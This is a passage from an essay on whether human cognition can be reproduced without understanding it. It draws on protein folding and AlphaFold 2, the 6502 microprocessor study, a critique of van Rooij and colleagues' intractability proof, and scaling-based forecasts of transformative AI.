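In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) trained a detailed model of a cortical cell to act as a perceptron, sorting up to 2,000 patterns into two classes. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. For a task like this, a builder could replace the cell with a weighted sum, even though imitating the cell exactly might need a deep network.

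The brain may still use the extra complexity for something else. The complexity comes largely from NMDA receptors, which evolution has preserved, and this suggests that it has some benefit. But these receptors also help synapses change during learning, and evolution could have kept them for that reason alone. Researchers could test this directly by replacing the detailed cells in a working circuit with simple ones and checking what the circuit can no longer do. The fly models are a rough version of this test. Simple units were good enough for feeding but couldn't produce coordinated walking, although missing gap junctions or inaccurate synapse strengths could also explain the failure.

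### Copying a chip without understanding it

Complete knowledge of every part may not explain how the whole works. Jonas and Kording failed to recover how the 6502 microprocessor handles information, even though they had a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Engineers had built the simulation by photographing the chip and tracing the wiring of its 3,510 transistors.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) describes a test in which Jonas and Kording disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. These transistors helped to carry out basic operations such as addition, which the chip can use in any program, but a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that those parts were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. The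 odour experiment with the virtual fly carries a similar risk of misinterpretation, because removing the mushroom body stopped the fly from navigating even though the rule that steered it was outside the brain.

The simulated chip ran the games anyway. To copy it, the engineers needed an accurate wiring diagram and a rule for how a transistor responds to its inputs, but they didn't need a theory of how the whole processor works. Similarly, it could be possible to emulate a brain without a theory of cognition. But a transistor in the 6502 behaves almost exactly like a switch, so one simple rule covers thousands of them. Nobody has yet measured the rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs for most of the worm's 302 neurons.

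## Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, often within seconds, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Physicists understand the forces between a protein's atoms much better than biologists understand a worm's neurons, but simulating how those forces fold the chain takes an enormous amount of computing. Biologists spent more than fifty years trying to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. In 2020 a neural network did this accurately for most of the proteins in a blind test, without simulating how they fold.

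### Levinthal's count

In *How to Fold Graciously*, Levinthal (1969) considered a protein of 150 amino acids. Its chain can rotate in 300 places, and its side chains add another 150 angles. He put the number of possible configurations at 10^300, which is what 300 rotations with ten settings each would give. But he calculated that a real protein could try at most about 10^8 configurations in the few seconds it takes to fold.

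Encyclopedia.pub gives figures for a chain of 100 amino acids. The number of shapes the chain can take depends on how many each amino acid can take, and the chain can't change shape more than about once a picosecond (10^-12 seconds).

| Shapes per amino acid | Shapes of the whole chain | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 billion years |
| 3 | 5 × 10^47 | 1.6 × 10^28 years |
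| 10 | 10^100 | 3 × 10^80 years |

Even the shortest of these times is about three times the age of the universe.

Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random. He thought that neighbouring amino acids quickly form stable pieces, which then guide the folding of the rest of the chain. In *Levinthal's paradox*, Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992) showed with a simple model that a small energy penalty for each wrong local arrangement is enough to reduce the search to a realistic time. The penalty is a few *kT*, where *kT* is the typical energy of thermal motion.

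For example, suppose each of 100 amino acids has one right setting and two wrong ones, and a wrong setting raises the energy by 3*kT*. Each wrong setting is then about a twentieth as common as the right one, so an amino acid is right about 91% of the time. If the amino acids settle independently, all 100 will be right in about one shape in 13,000, compared with one in 5 × 10^47 if all settings were equally likely.

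Computer scientists later proved that simplified versions of folding are hard in a stricter sense. In one model, a protein is a string of beads on a square grid. Some beads avoid water, and the task is to fold the string so that as many of these as possible touch each other. In *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998), Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method folds every possible string quickly. Fraenkel had already proved NP-completeness for another two-dimensional model.

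Such proofs cover the hardest strings anyone could construct, and Levinthal had already suggested why real proteins might be easier. He thought a random chain of 150 amino acids probably wouldn't need to have a unique fold, so the proteins in living things may be unusual in folding reliably into one shape. He also doubted that a protein has to reach its lowest-energy shape, since any sufficiently stable shape would do. One enzyme he studied was stable up to 90°C. A mutant form was equally stable once assembled, but it could assemble only below 37°C. The order of events therefore matters as well as the final energy, at least when two finished chains join, which was the slow step in this enzyme's assembly.

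### Simulating every atom

The direct way to predict a protein's shape is to simulate its folding. A program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms slightly and repeats. Each step covers about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), so a protein that folds in a millisecond takes about a trillion steps. Fraenkel cites a 1988 figure that simulating one nanosecond of folding took about 150 hours on a mainframe, even when the program ignored forces between distant atoms. At that speed, simulating a millisecond would take about 17,000 years.

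In 1999 IBM began a $100 million project to build Blue Gene, a supercomputer that was supposed to simulate protein folding by 2005. In *IBM gears up to gene challenge*, Crease (2003) wrote that it would have to be 500 times more powerful than existing computers. IBM reduced the risk by looking for other uses for the machine, such as climate research. The longest published protein simulations on the Blue Gene/L version covered only about 2 microseconds, according to a list in Shaw, Dror and colleagues' *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*.

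D. E. Shaw Research built Anton, a more specialised machine with circuits designed to calculate the forces between atoms. It started work in October 2008 and could simulate more than 15 microseconds a day, about a hundred times as much as general-purpose machines. One run simulated a small protein for 1,031 microseconds, compared with a previous record of 10 microseconds for any protein.

*How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen et al., 2011) reports simulations on Anton of twelve proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. Eleven folded into the shapes found in experiments. The twelfth was unstable in the simulation, so the researchers replaced it with a close relative, which folded. The results also supported Levinthal's idea about local guidance. Pieces of structure that formed briefly in the unfolded chain tended to form first during folding, and nine of the eleven proteins compared followed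 a single main route.

The simulations covered about 8 milliseconds in total, which is about a year and a half of computing at 15 microseconds a day. But the researchers had chosen small proteins that fold quickly. At the same speed, simulating a protein that takes one second to fold would take about 180 years.

### AlphaFold 2

Researchers test prediction methods in a contest called CASP, which has run since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures other laboratories are still measuring, and assessors later compare the predictions with the measurements. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and difficult proteins remained intractable.

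AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, won the 2020 contest, CASP14, by a wide margin. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms (a carbon atom is about 1.4 wide) in the position of a protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best entry. The measure leaves out the worst-placed 5% of each chain. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* lists AlphaFold 2's summed score in the contest as 244.0 and the second team's as 92.1. Outside the contest, the network's median error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer structures without a close relative in the training data.

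AlphaFold 2 first looks up similar sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, the amino acids there probably touch, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and repeatedly revises it to make the distances consistent. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.

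A second part of the network then places the amino acids in space. It moves them as separate pieces and often breaks the chain along the way, which a real protein doesn't do as it folds. A final step uses physical forces to correct impossible bonds but doesn't improve the measured accuracy.

Training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's specialised TPU chips. The trained network can predict the structure of a chain of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics processor, plus the time to search for related sequences. John Jumper, the paper's first author, knew how much slower physical simulation was because he was also an author of Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues' *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (2010), which used Anton.

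### What the eleven days leave out

DeepMind could train the network in eleven days only because biologists had already measured the protein structures it learned from. By 2021 they had measured the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, each of which had taken months or years. At six months each, that would be 50,000 years of work. In 1969 Levinthal hoped that enough X-ray measurements would reveal which local interactions matter most, but nobody had a large collection of them then.

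The network also depends on databases containing billions of protein sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two of these, average accuracy on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and accuracy on a few outliers changed by more than 20 points. Accuracy is also much lower for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

Research groups everywhere could use the same public structures, but methods that learned from them remained far less accurate until DeepMind found a better design. Jumper and colleagues built geometry into the network so that it could learn more from each example. They also used an early version to predict about 350,000 more structures, then trained a new network on the most reliable predictions and the measured structures. The eleven days don't include the work of finding this design or building DeepMind's completely different entry in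 the previous contest.

After AlphaFold 2 showed that such accuracy was possible, others could approach it much more quickly. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021) describes a network that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Its developers had seen DeepMind's presentation and tried related ideas.

### The cost of a simulation as a bound

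An accurate simulation of folding ends with the folded protein, so the computation it requires is an upper bound on the computation needed to find the shape. AlphaFold 2 showed how loose that bound can be. A forecaster in 2009 might have assumed that biologists would be able to predict most structures once a machine could simulate one second of folding in a day. Anton would have had to become 67,000 times faster, about sixteen doublings. At two years per doubling, the forecast would have been 2041, 21 years after CASP14.

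The forecaster couldn't have assumed that a shortcut existed, since some Busy Beaver machines seem to have none. But related proteins have similar shapes and real proteins fold reliably, which suggested that there was something for a network to learn. This didn't show how many examples the network would need.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape most likely to appear in the database of measured structures, but unlike a simulation, it doesn't show how the chain reaches that shape or how it moves afterwards. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published BioEmu, a network that generates a range of shapes for one protein. They trained it partly on physical simulations, so developing this faster method still required running the slow one first.

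*AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* reports that a database now holds more than 200 million AlphaFold predictions. AlphaFold slightly weakens Myers's objection to reading a brain's design from the genome, because a programmer can now predict the shape of a gene's protein without simulating the chemistry. But the programmer still can't tell from the shape of the protein RHEB that it helps control how cells multiply.

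### Birds and aircraft

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo challenged a common argument that transformative AI is far away. The argument is that the brain has some important property, that evolution took a long time to produce it, and that nobody knows how to reproduce it in a machine. The forum post *Why brains beat AI* argues similarly that AGI may need the brain's thousands of ways of processing information, its constant rewiring and its capacity for social learning.

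Kokotajlo thinks the human brain would look just as it does now even if a simple network ten times its size were enough for transformative AI. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, so evolution would have favoured a small, complicated brain even if a large, simple one could do the same work. If the brain would be complicated whether AI is easy or hard to build, its complexity is almost no evidence either way.

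Kokotajlo accepts that an objection of this kind could succeed if it showed that AI needs the property and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after networks reach the brain's size. For example, a machine that learns much more slowly than a person might make many expensive mistakes before it could run a company, and by then the world would have changed. He thinks this could be developed into a good argument, but he isn't yet persuaded by it.

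Kokotajlo also uses aircraft as weak evidence that size and training time are what matter most for AI. He and a research assistant collected figures for the power-to-weight ratio of engines, and found that engines matched bird muscle at about the time people first flew. He concludes that insight determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented. On this account, someone in the 1890s who followed engines as well as watching birds could have made a good forecast of when people would fly, though birds alone were not enough to predict a date.

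The forecaster would first have had to know that engines were the bottleneck. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* emphasises that the Wright brothers studied birds, developed simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. Engines and knowledge of lift improved over the same period, so Kokotajlo's graph can't separate their effects. He argues that powerful enough engines would eventually have made crude designs fly, but he also says Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine a hundred times stronger.

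Kokotajlo wanted people to examine more cases in which engineers imitate something in nature, and protein folding is a useful one. It supports his claim that a complicated natural process may have a simpler substitute. But slow simulation looked like the main obstacle to predicting protein structures, and making simulations a hundred times faster didn't solve the problem. The method that worked needed much less computing, but it also needed a large store of measurements.

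Kokotajlo's own milestone for AI is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. Cotra estimated a lifetime of brain activity at 10^24 FLOP. At Epoch's rate of growth in raw computing, the largest training runs would have passed that figure around 2022. An imaginary optimist in Kokotajlo's essay expects human-level AI within a few years of the milestone, but as of October 2026 nobody has built it. This counts only slightly against Kokotajlo, because he deliberately left open how to measure the network's size and training time.

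### What counts as success

Aircraft became useful without doing most of what birds do. They use far more energy than birds and can't land on a branch, but their builders could accept these shortcomings because they only wanted to fly. The builders of an AGI can't leave out difficult abilities in this way. The comparison suits transformative AI better, since a machine could change the economy while remaining worse than people at many things.

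Folding has an unusually clear measure of success because most of the proteins in the database have one main shape. Each measured structure gave AlphaFold 2 an exact target during training, and CASP could test its predictions against structures that were not in its training data. Some cognitive work is similar, since a computer can check a formal proof or test a program. But it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good, and even then people may disagree. Language models can learn from a huge amount of human writing, but much of it records people's conclusions without the thinking that led to them.

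AlphaFold 2 did worse where the sequence didn't determine a single structure. Jumper and colleagues found it much weaker on proteins that get their shape almost entirely from contact with other chains, because the network's input was only one chain at a time. Later versions addressed this by predicting several molecules together. Someone training a machine to make business decisions would also have to work out which surrounding facts to include, but would have no measured structure to check the output against when something was missing.

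## The 2024 claim to have proved that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein shapes from about 100,000 measured structures. Someone could try to make a machine behave like a person in a similar way, by training it on records of what people do in different situations. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved that no such method can work in practice.

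Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they accept that cognition is a form of computation, so they agree that some program could behave as people do. They also allow that it might run quickly, but they claim that finding it from examples would take more time and data than anyone will ever have. If they are right, they have found a lower bound on the search effort without a theory of how cognition works.

### An engineer with perfect data

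Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can collect examples of situations paired with things people might do in them, and the examples contain no errors or irrelevant details. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

They call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might display in situation *s*. The examples come from a distribution *D*, which determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour turns up. Ingenia also has a limit *K* on the length of the program, which represents the available memory. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, for which

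Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn at random. The fraction on the right is the score of a program that picks behaviours at random, and *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which Ingenia's program has to beat it. The margin can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. If *n* is 1,000 and *d* is 2, a margin of one in a million is enough. The required probability that Ingenia succeeds can be just as small.

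These concessions are deliberate, because if the task is intractable under such generous conditions, it should be at least as hard for real engineers, who have messy data and want a machine that does much better than chance.

To see what intractability would mean here, suppose a page of text describes a situation in *n* = 24,000 bits. A method that takes *n*^3 steps would need about 14 trillion steps, which a laptop could do in a few hours. A method that takes 2^*n* steps would need so many that the number has more than 7,000 digits.

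### The proof

The proof uses a standard technique in computer science. To show that a problem is hard, one shows that a fast way to solve it would also provide a fast way to solve another problem that is already known to be hard. The other problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It has nothing to do with people. Someone receives examples of *n*-bit questions with yes-or-no answers, along with a number *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

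1. Some efficient program of at most *k* bits answers every question correctly.
2. No program of at most *k* bits, however slow, is right with a probability of more than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

In the second case, no short program does much better than chance. With *n* at 10,000 and *c* at one half, the best one could beat a coin toss by only about one part in 10^30.

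Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, though it looks easy. A fast method for it would therefore give a fast method for every NP-complete problem, which almost all computer scientists think impossible. The task is hard because the answers can look random even when a short program produced them. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post, describes a similar situation. One player secretly builds a random circuit, and the other sees only some inputs and outputs. Under a standard assumption, the second player can't learn anything reliable about the circuit in a reasonable time beyond some statistical regularities, even though the circuit is easy to run.

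Now suppose that somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the questions as situations and the two answers as behaviours, so that chance is 1/2, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run the learning method on some examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on new examples and record how often it is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the best score.
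5. If the best score is clearly better than chance, conclude that the first case is true. Otherwise, conclude that the second is.

In the first case a good program exists, so the learning method will sooner or later find one that beats chance, while in the second no such program exists. The tests can detect even a small advantage. On 40,000 new questions, a program that guesses will usually score within half a percentage point of 50%, so one that is right 51% of the time can be distinguished from guessing.

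The whole procedure would be fast, because each run is fast and the number of runs grows only polynomially. But Hirahara's result implies that no fast procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance exists, so there can't be one for AI-by-Learning either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

### Decoys

They conclude that AGI is not inevitable and that nobody will create it by machine learning in the next few decades. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a fast procedure for it, and that the theorem shows none exists. ScienceBlog quotes Guest as saying that the world would run out of natural resources long before anyone had enough computing power to create AGI by machine learning.

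The paper applies the same argument to parts of cognition such as language, reasoning and perception, on the grounds that they are just as open-ended as the whole. By this argument, engineers couldn't avoid the problem by having a machine learn these abilities separately. If each part could be learned quickly and the parts combined quickly, engineers would have a fast method for the whole, which the paper claims to have proved impossible.

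Van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing AI systems can't even approximately match human behaviour, because they were built in a limited time. They call these systems "decoys", which seem human in casual tests but not in rigorous ones. They cite studies in which neural networks failed to recognise speech as people do and language models mishandled less common features of language. These studies show that particular systems differed from people, but they don't favour the theorem over the ordinary view that the systems were imperfect and could improve. The theorem, if it applied, would have the much stronger implication that no system built in a feasible time can beat random behaviour by even a small margin.

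### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy published a critique of the proof in the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) summarises the objection. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that some functions are impossible to learn in a feasible time even though examples of them are easy to generate, but they did not prove that human behaviour is one of these functions.

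The gap is in the first step of the procedure, which replaces the examples of human behaviour with examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. These can come from any distribution. A learning method that worked only on human behaviour would be all an AI company needs, but it would be useless for solving Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence wouldn't contradict Hirahara's result.

The theorem is therefore about a method that succeeds on every distribution for which success is possible. Nothing in the formal definition of AI-by-Learning is specific to people, since "situation" and "behaviour" are only labels for strings of bits. Perfect data and a low standard of success make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but having to succeed on every such distribution makes it much harder. Because Ingenia's task is not easier overall, a lower bound on its difficulty need not hold for the real one.

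Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would make it intractable to learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. Neural networks have done this well since 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues say that a hard problem may still be solvable for trivially simple situations, but that doesn't explain this case, because a typical input picture, 224 pixels on each side, takes about 1.2 million bits. People also supplied the labels, so naming the pictures is a small sample of human behaviour.

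Because the standard of success is low, a simple example shows how different human behaviour is from the distributions that make the theorem true. Suppose the situations are remarks in a conversation and the behaviours are strings of up to a hundred letters. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so a random one is almost never something a person might say. A program that always answers "I don't know" would do far better, because people often say that. It would solve the problem as the paper defines it without learning anything. Nobody would call it human-like, so a useful lower bound would need a higher standard as well as the right distribution.

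### Inductive bias and structure

Every learning method favours some patterns over others, and computer scientists call this its inductive bias. A method with no bias couldn't learn anything, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples.

Suppose a hundred switches control a lamp, which is on when an odd number of switches in some secret group are up. The other switches do nothing. A method that looks for switches whose positions correlate with the lamp will find nothing, because each switch is up equally often whether the lamp is on or off. Pairs of switches don't correlate with the lamp either, and neither does any other group except the secret one. But someone who suspects a rule of this kind can usually work out the group from the same data, using school algebra and little more than a hundred examples.

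Theorists often study what a method can do without any helpful assumptions about the data. In the standard model of learning, as Hirahara and Nanashima (2021) describe it, the learner must succeed on every function that a circuit of polynomial size can compute, whatever the distribution of examples. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) finds that the usual way of training neural networks is fundamentally limited under such conditions, and gives this as a reason assumptions about the data are often crucial in practice. The geometry built into AlphaFold 2 was one such assumption.

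A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek on a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions all the time. Some are bad, and nobody has shown that any set of them is good enough for AGI. But a proof that every learner must fail on human data has to account for the assumptions built into particular learners, and Guerzhoy considers this one of the main barriers to repairing the argument.

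His other comparison is with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. The problem is NP-complete, but many lists are easy to decide because of their structure. If each condition mentions at most two things, for example "Ann or Bob works on Monday", a computer can always find the answer quickly. Human behaviour may likewise have a structure that makes it easy to learn, even though the general learning problem is intractable.

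### The claim in 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy as of October 2026. In a newer article, van Rooij and Guest repeat the conclusion as a warning to psychologists who use AI systems as models of the mind or as substitutes for people in experiments. They list several traps, including treating AI systems as minds and treating them as theories, and again call the systems decoys that cannot scale. They argue that because every existing system took hours, months or years to create, rather than millennia, none can realistically have people's general abilities.

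Part of their case doesn't depend on the theorem. According to Radboud University, where both work, they compare AI models to tide tables. People could predict high and low tide long before they knew what caused them, and nobody thinks the tables explain the tides. This is a good reason not to infer how the mind works from a machine that behaves like a mind. *How hard is cognitive science?* (2021), by Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij, had already analysed how hard it is to work out a system's cognitive processes from its behaviour.

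But the tide tables are poor evidence that behaviour is impossible to learn from data. Their makers did not understand gravity but succeeded because the tides follow regular cycles, and the same method would have failed on random numbers.

### Whether complexity limits AI

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen replies to a related argument that hard problems will prevent AI systems from becoming much more capable than people. In one version, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that if designing a mind takes work proportional to the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design another only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The second AI would have about 70% of the first one's intelligence, and each later generation would be less intelligent than the one before.

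Like the commenters who answered Squark, Gwern objects that a practical problem rarely requires an exact solution in every possible case. For example, programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. AlphaFold 2 predicts many protein structures accurately, even though simplified versions of protein folding have been proved NP-complete.

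Some of Gwern's objections to the Ingenia Theorem fail. He suggests accepting approximate answers and using randomised methods, but van Rooij and colleagues already allow both. His suggestion to specialise in the cases that actually arise does work, and is essentially Guerzhoy's objection.

He also argues that complexity classes describe how fast the required resources grow, not how large they are. The theorem is about what happens as *n* increases without limit. Van Rooij and colleagues say that situations of human-level complexity are already large enough to require astronomical resources, but the proof doesn't give the amount needed at any particular size. Even exponentially growing requirements can be manageable at the sizes someone cares about.

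Gwern also suggests changing the problem to one that doesn't require examples of human behaviour. For example, a program can learn chess by playing against itself, or learn to prove theorems by having a computer check its attempts. So even a valid proof that AI-by-Learning is intractable for human data wouldn't rule out every route to AGI.

Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that if some problems are hard for all computers, they are probably hard for brains too. To surpass people, a machine would only need imperfect methods that are better than theirs. A forum post called *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. That is too strong, because much of modern encryption depends on problems that nobody can solve quickly, and a clever machine might be unable to solve them either. But Gwern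 notes that spies who want to read a secret message often steal the key instead of breaking the encryption, so a hard problem may not prevent someone from getting the result they want.

### What a proof about people would need

Someone could try to repair the theorem by finding a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. Such parts probably exist. Suppose a woman encrypts messages by hand using a secret key she has memorised. If the cipher is secure, no feasible method can learn from examples how she will encrypt the next message, although the task is easy for her. But her friends can't predict the result either, and nobody would say that a machine lacks human intelligence because it failed to guess her key. If she tells the machine the key, the task becomes easy. Repairing the proof would therefore require finding something that is hard to learn and that a human-like machine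 must be able to do, which requires a precise definition of "human-like".

Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can deal with situations of any kind and, given pen and paper, could in principle carry out any computation. This does not justify a theorem about arbitrary distributions, because being able to follow any rule when told it is different from behaving according to an arbitrary hidden rule. A person has to be given the rule before following it, and a machine could be given it too.

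Another obstacle is that a single case of a problem can't be intractable in the technical sense. If some program behaves as people do, then a very fast method exists that ignores the examples and prints that program. Nobody knows how to write this method, but because it exists, a hardness proof must cover a whole family of cases that the engineer can't distinguish in advance. The proof that sorting a pack of cards takes at least 226 comparisons works because a shuffled pack can be in any order. A similar proof about people would need a family of ways that human behaviour could be, as far as the engineer knows. The family would have to leave out whatever the engineer can already rule out, and what remained would still have to be hard to learn.

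Defining that family requires describing at least part of the structure of human behaviour. The description need not be a full theory of cognition, just as the sorting proof doesn't require a theory of cards. But it is more than van Rooij and colleagues provide, so they haven't obtained a lower bound on the difficulty of reproducing human cognition while remaining ignorant of how it works.

Any such description also has to be compatible with children, who learn to behave like people from a few years of experience. Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia use any method, so if their theorem applied to human behaviour, it would seem to rule out raising a child. They could reply that children start with inherited biases suited to the task. That is probably true, but it would mean that learning is feasible with the right biases, and it remains uncertain how hard it would be for an engineer to find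 them.

Evolution produced creatures with human-level language, and Guerzhoy uses this to question an assumption behind all arguments of this kind, that NP-complete problems have no fast solution (P ≠ NP). If producing such creatures were intractable, he argues, then either the assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt the assumption. These aren't the only two options, because evolution had to solve only one case of limited size, and it had an enormous number of animals and a very long time to do it. A simpler possibility is that producing such creatures was never intractable.

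Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is feasible. He expects that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone proves that one is possible.

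## Language models

Language models are the closest anyone has come to the demonstration Guerzhoy describes. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. During training, the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and a program adjusts the network's parameters to slightly raise the probability of the actual next token. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. The developers don't give the model a grammar or a theory of how people think.

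In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The reader has to say what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". Grammar doesn't determine the answer, so Levesque thought a machine would need to know about everyday objects and reason about them. Within about a decade, language models were answering more than 90% of such questions correctly.

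The 2023 post *10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that a system trained hard enough on a difficult, general problem will learn to reason abstractly. It notes that even Yudkowsky, who had expected general reasoning to be fairly easy to develop, thought builders would first need some understanding of the algorithms behind it. One commenter replies that training hard isn't enough without varied data and good learning algorithms. The data matter a great deal because they consist of text by people who could already reason. Like AlphaFold 2, language models show how easily a machine can learn from a large store of records, but not how hard it would be to do without one.

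The same post suggests a way to estimate the remaining work. If AI systems can already do the jobs of a fifth of the brain's neurons, a system five times as large might do all of them. A commenter similarly estimated that it would take a system about five times the size of GPT-4, before allowing for better algorithms. At Epoch's growth rate for raw computing, the largest training runs would have passed five times GPT-4's computation in 2024, and AGI did not follow. The method assumes that the rest of the brain's work is no harder to learn than the part machines already do, much as Moravec assumed that the rest of the brain resembles the retina.

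### Telling a model from a person

Two better-known methods estimate the remaining difficulty from performance alone. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed the first, which Epoch calls the direct approach, in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. It is a quantitative version of Turing's imitation game. If an expert can't tell a model's work from a person's, even over a long stretch, the model must be at least as competent as the person at that work.

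Even a perfect predictor can't be certain what somebody will write next, so prediction error has a floor. The amount by which a model's average error exceeds the floor is its excess error. For human text, this is the average of

ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the probability that a person would write a given token at that point and *q* is the probability the model gives it. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A perfect judge who reads a text and compares *p* with *q* gains exactly this much evidence per token, on average, about whether a person wrote it.

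Suppose the excess is 0.01 nats per token. The judge starts with even odds and wants to reach odds of 100 to 1. That takes ln 100, or about 4.6 nats of evidence, so the judge needs

4.6 / 0.01 = 460 tokens,

or roughly 350 words. Halving the excess would double the length. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the length by a "slowdown" factor, which they put somewhere between about 10 and 290. With a factor of 50, a person would need 23,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper. The factor is mostly a guess, but they describe an experiment that could measure it. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% confident about who or what wrote it.

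The next step is to find how much computation a given excess requires. Experiments on language models fit the formula

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the floor. The constants come from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, who found *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. If a trainer divides the computation between *N* and *D* in the best way, the excess falls with about the 0.15th power of the computation. Doubling the length of text a judge needs therefore takes about 90 times as much computation. Reaching 0.01 nats would take around 6 × 10^32 FLOP, which lies between Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors. It would also take about 2.6 × 10^17 tokens of text, or 30 million for every person alive.

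Barnett and Besiroglu regard the result as an upper bound, because a machine can be competent without being mistaken for a person. A program that plays Go very well may play nothing like a human. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives the example of programming. If nobody can tell an AI's code from an expert programmer's, the AI can program, but it could also be a good programmer with a recognisable style.

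However, the bound depends on the accuracy of the formula. *E* comes from fitting a curve to one kind of network trained on one collection of text and assuming that the curve holds at far larger scales. If the loss of such networks levels off above the true unpredictability of human writing, a model could get very close to *E* and still be easy to recognise. The slowdown factor may also vary with the task. Only a judge who can follow a proof will notice a false step in it, so establishing competence requires an expert, who may need much more time for some texts than for others.

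The formula also does not give the length of text that matters. Barnett and Besiroglu's colleagues guessed that transformative AI would have to remain convincing for between about 3,000 and 142,000 tokens. Combined with the other uncertainties, this range left some probability that transformative AI required only as much computation as developers had already used, so the estimate had to be corrected for the fact that it had not arrived. Epoch AI later turned the approach into a model that produces dates, and warned that these were not its authors' all-things-considered views.

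Developers have since also improved models by training them on problems with checkable answers, a method the formula doesn't describe. This training has driven much of the progress in mathematics and programming. A model trained this way can solve a problem that most mathematicians can't, yet write prose that readers recognise as a machine's. The direct approach gives an upper bound because a model can be competent at a task without imitating humans well, and this example suggests that the bound is loose for checkable work.

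### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Like Moravec's and Cotra's estimates, this measure uses people as the reference, but it is based on their working time instead of their brains.

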